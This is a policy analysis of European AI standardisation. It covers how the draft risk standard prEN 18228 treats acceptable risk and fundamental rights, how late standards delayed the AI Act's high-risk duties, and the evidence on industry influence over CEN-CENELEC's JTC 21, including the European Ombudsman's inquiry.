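A fixed threshold would let buyers compare products, give small companies a clear target, and let inspectors check the result without first reconstructing the company's reasoning. Presumption of conformity strengthens the case for one. If the EU cites prEN 18228 in its present form, a company could choose its own pass mark by an approved procedure, even though it has the most to gain from a low one. An authority that considers 80% too low may then have to prove that the company does not comply.

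A single threshold for every high-risk system would make little sense. prEN 18228 has to cover CV-screening tools, medical software and systems that control power supplies, which can harm people in different ways. Even within recruitment, a fixed threshold can conflict with the law, as the American four-fifths rule would in Britain. A threshold can also become a target, so that a company that could easily reach 95% stops at 80%. And a committee of technical experts has a weak claim to decide how much discrimination a society should tolerate.

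The Commission's advice falls between these positions. The JRC accepts that a standard need not prescribe measures for every system, but wants clear requirements for both processes and outcomes, along with the main criteria that companies must observe. The Commission reviews finished standards against a checklist, under which the text should leave no room for arbitrary choices and tests should be reproducible. A procedure that lets two companies reach opposite conclusions about the same tool would seem to fail this review, unless the clauses on setting criteria are strict enough to explain the difference.

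JTC 21 could leave the general standard without numbers and add default thresholds for particular uses, since the Commission's request allows specifications for individual sectors. A supplement for recruitment could name the comparisons every provider must make, set a default threshold for each, and require providers that depart from a default to publish their reasons. Providers would then find it harder to choose a convenient threshold unnoticed, although the supplement would not settle what counts as fair.

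### Whether probability and severity can measure rights

Product-safety law traditionally protects people from injuries such as burns and electric shocks. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* points out that the AI Act applies the same system, including the CE mark on approved products, to fundamental rights such as privacy, freedom of expression and protection from discrimination.

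The definitions are a serious attempt to fit rights into this framework. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 takes them from an earlier version of prEN 18228. Under these definitions, harm includes interference with fundamental rights, and severity need not be a number. A company judges severity by the nature and strength of the harm, how many people it affects, whether anyone can remedy it, and whether it affects children or others at particular risk.

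This approach has clear practical advantages. It makes a company look for discrimination before it sells a product, using methods its engineers already know, instead of waiting for a victim to sue. Many companies would otherwise make only a general promise to respect rights, which testers could do little with. A right can also be at risk in the ordinary sense, since some designs are more likely than others to lead to discrimination.

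The objection is that calculating risk means adding up harm across people, even though a right protects each person individually. Suppose one version of the CV tool wrongly rejects 300 qualified applicants a year, spread evenly across the population. A new version wrongly rejects only 150, but all of them are disabled. By a simple count, the new version halves the harm, but a court would probably find it far worse. A careful company would notice this, because the definition of severity mentions people at particular risk. But the company has to decide how much weight to give them, whereas a court would decide whether the law permits the unequal treatment at all.

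The probability of harm to rights is also hard to estimate. A manufacturer will usually hear about it when a machine injures a worker, but a job applicant whom an AI system unfairly rejects sees only a rejection email. The draft requires companies to collect information after a product goes on sale, but they will receive few complaints about harm that the people affected can't see. A low complaint rate could then be mistaken for evidence of low risk.

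Probability and severity therefore seem useful for finding threats to rights and deciding which to investigate first, but they seem a poor basis for declaring an interference with a right acceptable. A standard could use them to identify threats and then require a separate legal check of each one. Whether prEN 18228 does this depends largely on its Annex C on fundamental rights, which has a section on how protection varies and another on setting criteria for acceptable interference.

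The binding clauses require companies to manage risks to fundamental rights, but the most specific guidance on how to do so is in Annex C, which is informative and therefore optional. This is partly excusable because legal protection differs between countries and situations, and a binding clause might misstate the law. But product engineers have less experience with rights than with any other part of the standard, so this is probably where they most need firm instructions.

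The 2025 draft of EN 18286 reproduced prEN 18228's definition of *verification*, the process of confirming that a product meets its requirements, with a note listing ways to verify that a company had dealt with risks to rights. These included consulting the people affected, bringing in independent experts and asking the public bodies that enforce those rights. In the May 2026 text of prEN 18228, the definition no longer has this note. JTC 21 may have moved the list to another clause or to Annex C, so its absence from the definition doesn't prove that the committee dropped the idea. Companies could also have ignored the list, because it only gave possible methods.

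### An established method or the latest one

Providers must consider the "generally acknowledged state of the art" when they judge whether a system is fit for sale. The draft defines this as accepted good practice, which does not necessarily include "the latest scientific research still in an experimental stage". Such a rule is uncontroversial in other industries, because people don't want manufacturers to rely on safety tests that other laboratories have not yet been able to repeat.

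The rule is more awkward to apply to AI. The JRC noted in 2024 that many techniques reach products very soon after leaving the laboratory, and that existing international standards did not cover many modern systems. A company could build its CV tool on a language model released last month and test it for bias with methods designed for much simpler programs. If researchers have just found that the new model infers an applicant's age from their writing style, the company may be able to argue that the test for this is still experimental.

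This narrows the concept of risk to dangers for which accepted methods exist. But the standard becomes more demanding over time without any change to its text, because a test that is experimental in 2026 may be ordinary practice by 2029. The company would still have to deal with a danger it knew about, because Article 9 covers known and reasonably foreseeable risks. A better rule might require companies to test a new technique as thoroughly as its novelty warrants, even when the best available test is not yet well established.

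The Commission, not vendors, asked for the limit, since the wording is almost identical to a passage in its request. The request also supplied the definition of risk as probability and severity. Both phrases were written before the committee's engineers had drafted anything, so any explanation of how they entered the standard has to start with the request.

### How late standards delayed the law

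The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, and set a deadline of April 2025. In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays. The Commission issued a revised request on 23 June 2025 with a deadline of 31 August, ten weeks later, and the committees missed that deadline too. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated on 21 October 2026, lists EN 18286 as the only harmonised standard finished by then, so prEN 18228 is still under development, apparently with no published enquiry result.

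The duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, when companies would still have lacked the documents meant to show them how to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to tie the start of the duties to a decision that standards and other support were ready, with final dates in case this took too long. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. Parliament took its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed on 29 June (Council of the European Union, 2026). The resulting law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

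| High-risk systems | Old date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI within products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

In a recital to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the EU's legislators wrote that compliance had become a heavier burden than they expected because the standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment bodies that the Act needs. Standards delivered on time might therefore not have prevented a postponement altogether.

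The missing standards may not have justified the delay. Harmonised standards are voluntary, and the legislators wrote the Act's requirements so that a company could meet them without using the standards. The company with the CV tool could have begun checking for discrimination in 2024. The Act also lets the European Commission write its own *common specifications* if the standards bodies fail to produce the standards. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it did not plan to use this power at that stage but might publish guidance to fill the gaps.

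However, without a standard, a large company can pay lawyers to work out what "appropriate" means, while a small one may give up or guess wrongly. Authorities in different countries might also have interpreted the word differently, which harmonised standards exist to prevent. These problems are real, but the delay shifts part of the burden to people who apply for jobs in the meantime. Existing equality and data protection laws still cover them, but the Act's duty to look for such faults before a sale does not yet apply.

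The delay also gives JTC 21 more power than its formal role, which is only to describe one way of meeting the law. Its missed deadlines helped to postpone the law, and any company that would rather comply later benefits when agreement takes longer. This does not show that anyone slowed the work deliberately, and the JRC attributed the early delays to the difficulty of agreeing on new projects and their scope.

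The Commission's insistence on the right concept of risk probably also caused some of the delay, because JTC 21 had to write new texts where it might have adapted ISO's. It can't explain the whole delay, since EN 18286, which replaces ISO/IEC 42001, was the first standard ready. Accepting the ISO text would have given companies something to follow sooner, but it would also have given a legal presumption to firms that ranked the stalling fault above the 300 rejected applicants. CEN and CENELEC have until December 2027, when the recruitment duties start to apply, to finish the risk standard. The Commission's request expires earlier, on 28 February 2027, unless the Commission extends it.

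## Who writes the European AI standards: the dispute over industry capture

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21, the committee that has to finish the European risk standard, in June 2021. Its standards will affect how carefully companies check AI systems for discrimination and other harm, and many of the people who write them work for companies that sell such systems. In January 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory published *Bias baked in*, which argues that large technology companies dominate the committee and push for light rules that could greatly weaken the AI Act. The European Commission defends the process. The public evidence shows that these companies have plenty of opportunity to influence the standards and suggests that some have tried, but it does not show that they have changed a text in their favour.

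### Votes, observers and confidentiality

Experts appointed by national standards bodies draft JTC 21's texts in five working groups. National delegations take strategic decisions in a plenary, and the national bodies vote on the drafts. About 200 registered participants from 22 European countries attended the November 2025 plenary in Copenhagen, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025). Each national body settles its position beforehand in a *mirror committee*, a national group that follows the European work, and the rules require the head of delegation to keep to that position.

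Other participants can speak but not vote. The European Commission has seven officials registered as observers, five of them from the unit that supervises how the AI Act is implemented. They explain the law and comment on drafts but do not write them. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of detail and with how the standards fitted together. EU law also gives four organisations a right to take part: ANEC for consumers, ETUC for workers, ECOS for the environment and Small Business Standards (SBS) for small companies.

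Outsiders cannot easily find out who else is involved. CEN and CENELEC do not publish the committee's minutes or a list of its members. Participants can see a list on a password-protected platform, but it shows which national body appointed each expert, not who employs them. A code of conduct also forbids participants from revealing who said something, or who that person works for, unless it is in the official minutes or the person agrees.

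Rules like these can help engineers speak freely, but they also stop participants from naming a company they have seen push for a change. One participant from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the rules were too broad to allow any discussion of who was on the committee. The code's wording is narrower, but a cautious participant could easily read it as forbidding such discussion.

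### Two counts of the membership

Without an official list, Corporate Europe Observatory made its own. It searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21" and counted people who mentioned the committee on their profiles, along with people whom others clearly described as members. It added a few more from online biographies for talks and conferences. This produced 143 names:

| Group | People | Share |
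|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55%. More than half of the corporate representatives came from European companies and nearly a quarter from American ones. Most European companies had only one representative, while Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four.

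Corporate Europe Observatory could not confirm every name, but several insiders said the list looked accurate. The organisation sees no reason to think that some kinds of member are more likely than others to mention the committee online. That seems doubtful, because a consultant looking for clients has more reason to advertise the work than a civil servant.

The list is also incomplete. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts the number of registered experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, including all 143 people on the list, companies and consultancies would have needed to supply only 23 of the other 57, or about 40%, to keep their majority. The estimate is therefore fairly robust, but a modest bias towards people who promote themselves could overturn it.

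At that time the European Commission agreed that industry "still represents the majority of participants". But a year later it cited a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness had sent to members in March 2025, asking about their nationality, gender and the interests they represented. According to the Commission, the replies showed that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The Commission did not give the number of replies or the size of each group, and the full results are on the password-protected platform.

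Both counts could be right, because they may classify consultants differently. If the 24 consultants in the LinkedIn sample had called themselves independent, the corporate share would have been 38% and everyone else would have made up 62%. People who care about inclusiveness may also have been more likely to answer the questionnaire, and some members may have joined or left between the two counts.

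Consultants should be classified by who pays them, which may be a ministry or a company such as Amazon, but they don't have to declare this publicly. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's sources suggested that large companies pay consultants to represent them in countries where they have no office. The membership question can't be settled unless someone publishes every registered expert's employer, each consultant's relevant clients, and attendance at meetings.

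Even a perfect register of participants would reveal little about who writes the standards. An official on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that, in practice, about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write the standards. A record of who proposed each clause would therefore be more useful than a better count of participants.

### Industry in the national committees

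A few national bodies publish the membership lists of their mirror committees, so better data exists for those committees. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry made up more than half of the French AI committee, while civil society made up 4%. In Britain, whose national body still takes part in European standards work, more than half of the 89 members came from industry and two came from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 members came from industry. Mirror committees decide how countries vote, so in that respect these figures matter more than the LinkedIn count.

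A multinational can join the national body in every country where it has a branch, as long as it pays the membership fees. It can then argue for the same position in several countries before their delegations meet. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, recalled an expert defending a comment by a colleague who had joined through another country's national body. Another expert, who asked to remain anonymous, had seen people from seven countries make very similar points and later realised that they all had the same manager.

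This is a serious problem for a body that works by consensus. Under CEN's definition of consensus, seven employees of one company ought to count as one interest. But participants at a JTC 21 meeting hear only a speaker's name and country, so someone who doesn't know where the seven work could reasonably mistake one company's view for broad agreement. The accounts come from a few people whom a critical organisation chose to quote, and they do not show how often this happens. Publishing affiliations would make it much easier to find out.

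Other evidence is weaker. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, but they had to present the positions their national committees had agreed. Microsoft also provided the venue for a plenary in Dublin in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored one in Turin that November, which may have earned the companies some goodwill but did not give them a vote. The European Commission replied that the host country's national body chooses the venue and that the meeting after Dublin took place at a university in Bath.

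### Teams, volunteers and unfamiliar questions

Mélanie Gornet interviewed JTC 21 experts for a doctoral thesis at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris. *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (Gornet, 2025) found that experts from large companies tend to work in teams, because their employers can afford it. Academics and civil society experts often found the process frustrating because they struggled to find the time and money for it. Someone working alone has to miss some of the meetings and drafts that a team could divide among its members.

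Gornet also found that the AI Act's emphasis on ethics and fundamental rights confused technical specialists, who were under pressure to deliver good standards on time. In her view, standards bodies avoid difficult choices about values by keeping their texts general. She warned that JTC 21's main standard on trustworthiness might largely repeat existing ethical and legal requirements.

Her findings point to a possible cause of vague standards other than industry capture. Well-meaning engineers who don't know how to specify fairness may write the same vague clause that a company would welcome because it wants freedom to make its own decisions. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, also describes JTC 21's standards as focused on procedure and documentation. It suggests that a new benchmarking institute could take up the questions JTC 21 avoids or answers inadequately.

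Gornet would instead write standards for particular uses of AI, where the technology and context are clear enough to support specific requirements. This would probably help the confused specialists, but it could burden volunteers, since more standards would mean more meetings. Her warning about the trustworthiness standard may be less urgent now, since the later draft on human oversight includes tests for automation bias that the Act does not specify.

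The EU tries to reduce the imbalance with public money. According to the European Commission, its grants average €1.65 million a year for SBS, €1.37 million for ANEC, €833,000 for ECOS and €366,000 for ETUC. These grants have to cover the organisations' work on all kinds of standards, not only AI. The Commission's evaluation found that EU funding offset most of their costs, but long procedures and the expense of taking part still caused difficulties.

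ANEC, ECOS, ETUC and SBS distinguished access from influence in their *Annex III proposals for CEN CENELEC governance review* (2022), arguing that openness alone does not guarantee "effective participation". In JTC 21, ANEC has experts in every working group and ETUC leads the inclusiveness task group, while ECOS mostly monitors the work.

SBS holds a more powerful position as convenor of Working Group 2, which writes the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. In its criticism of ISO's AI committee, Corporate Europe Observatory points out that convenors have significant power because they decide when a working group has reached consensus. By the same reasoning, an association of small businesses has considerable power over the European risk standard, which counts against the claim that the largest companies control the committee.

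But SBS represents businesses too. A small maker of CV-screening software may want cheap compliance as much as Microsoft does, although it probably has more to gain from precise instructions because it cannot afford a large legal department. SBS's position is evidence against control by a few large companies, but much weaker evidence against the influence of industry as a whole.

### When a standard becomes part of EU law

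Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have made the committee's membership a wider public concern. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law even though private organisations write them. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's summary, it did so because these organisations work under an EU mandate and following their standards gives a presumption of conformity. The court also said the Commission must subject the work to "detailed monitoring" and check the final drafts before citing them.

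Two organisations had asked the Commission for copies of certain harmonised standards, which the standards bodies normally sell. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the court ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them, because people should have free access to the law.

The European Commission argues that this right begins only when the Official Journal cites a standard. Until then, following the draft brings no presumption of conformity, so the draft has no legal effect. The Commission applies the same argument to minutes, agendas and experts' contributions, and adds that disclosing preparatory material would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

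This reading of the judgment is coherent, but it gives the public access only when it is too late to influence the text. EN 18286, the quality management standard, reached that stage in October 2026, and the Commission must now, by its own account, disclose it on request. The public still has no comparable right to learn who proposed the standard's clauses or which alternatives the committee rejected.

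### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory had already asked the Commission, in May 2025, for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the minutes of Working Group 2. On 16 July it complained to the European Ombudsman. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, open up minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. In August the Commission replied to the May request, saying that it did not hold the affiliations or receive the minutes directly.

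Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry on 26 September. In her letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she questioned the Commission's earlier claim that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it. She wrote that this claim was difficult to reconcile with recent judgments. She asked thirteen questions and requested documents for inspection, including a list of members and their affiliations.

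In its reply of February 2026, the European Commission accepted that it had a central role before, during and after the drafting, but maintained that it could not interfere with the technical content. It also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, so that requirement would exclude companies that sell AI and deprive the committee of their expertise.

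The Commission has a good argument against excluding those companies, but it does not answer the request for disclosure. A Microsoft engineer could keep drafting standards after the committee published who employed them, and so could a consultant after naming a client. The Commission said only that someone would have to assess how disclosure would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model.

Anjinho was not fully satisfied either. In April 2026 she wrote that the reply had clarified how the Commission monitored the work, but that important issues remained, especially transparency. In her letter, published as the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she noted that the Court of Justice had not decided whether the public interest might also require disclosure of minutes and participant lists. She asked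 for a meeting to discuss what legal means the Commission had for demanding more openness.

Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. The summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) gives three reasons: the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and it was working to increase civil society's participation. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it had to make the standards bodies more transparent, and made several suggestions. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced the decision two days later and put that request in its headline.

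Both sides can find support in this result, but Anjinho investigated the Commission's conduct, not whether companies had captured JTC 21. The finding of good administration does not rule out that a company had too much influence in a working group, and the call for transparency does not imply that one did.

### Publication without a formal vote

While the inquiry was under way, CEN and CENELEC changed the procedure for the late standards. At a joint meeting on 14–16 October 2025, their technical boards adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* calls an exceptional package of measures:

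1. A small group of experts who were already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts.
2. The working groups would receive the drafts for information and final comments.
3. Each draft would go to public enquiry in the usual way.
4. If the enquiry result was positive, CEN and CENELEC could publish the standard without a formal vote. They would leave the comments from the enquiry for the next version.

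The last step weakens the enquiry considerably. Suppose a disability organisation finds that a draft's bias test misses people who use screen readers. Under the full procedure, the committee could correct the test before the formal vote, but under the shorter one, the faulty test goes into the published standard if the national bodies approve the draft at enquiry. The organisation has no vote, so it can prevent this only by persuading enough national bodies to oppose the whole draft.

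Several members of JTC 21 objected, warning that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to the law firm CMS's note *Speed vs Safety* (2025). Critics said that a smaller drafting group and fewer steps weakened a core principle of standardisation. The affected drafts dealt with trustworthiness, datasets and bias, the subjects on which agreement was already proving difficult and on which people outside industry arguably had the most to contribute.

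CEN-CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary, that it had consulted the four publicly funded organisations, and that the enquiry remained open to everyone. It wanted the standards ready by the end of 2026 because companies needed them to comply with the Act. Delay also harmed the public, because it was already strengthening the case for postponing the law.

The new procedure is weak evidence of capture. The technical boards adopted it after the European Commission urged CEN and CENELEC to deal with the delays, and some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large technology companies of wanting to slow the work. If they were right, a faster procedure went against those companies' wishes. It could still help them, since people whose employers pay for regular attendance are the most likely to count as "already active". But ANEC and ETUC also have active experts, so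 the effect depends on who joined the drafting group.

### Membership, influence and the text

Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires a public purpose, a shift away from it, and evidence that a group intended and helped cause the shift. The purpose stated in the Commission's request is to help minimise the risks that AI poses to health, safety and fundamental rights. Companies' share of JTC 21, whether it was 38% or 55%, was large enough to give them an opportunity to move the standards away from that purpose, but the membership counts don't show what they did with it.

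The best evidence of attempted capture concerns ISO/IEC 42001, which the Commission rejected as a basis for quality management. An expert who sat on both the ISO/IEC and European committees told Corporate Europe Observatory of "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use it. A Microsoft employee edited both the ISO text and the corresponding item in JTC 21. The dispute delayed the start of the work by more than a year.

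The companies lost that dispute. JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 instead, and the committee's draft risk standard defines risk in terms of harm to people, as the Act does. This suggests that companies applied pressure but that the Commission and other members could resist it. Some interviewees thought the companies were aiming for the delay itself. That is possible, since late standards helped to postpone the law, but a company that sincerely considered ISO/IEC 42001 good enough would have argued for it in the same way.

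It is harder to find a case where industry succeeded in changing the text. The draft risk standard lets companies set their own levels of acceptable risk and limits test methods to accepted ones. Both features suit industry, but they come from the Act and the Commission's request, so neither shows that vendors on the committee weakened a stronger text.

The risk standard's definition of verification no longer includes the note on checking how a company had dealt with risks to rights. The committee may have moved the note, or a company may have wanted it removed. The comments JTC 21 received, along with each commenter's employer, would help show which explanation is right. Emails and leaked documents provided that kind of evidence in the case of Dual_EC_DRBG.

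CEN and CENELEC could publish such a record for each standard once the Official Journal has cited it. By then the draft would effectively no longer be confidential, and the companies' engineers could have contributed as before. Researchers could check whether one company had submitted comments through several countries, and whether the committee accepted those comments more often than ones from consumer groups or trade unions. EN 18286 would be the obvious one to start with.
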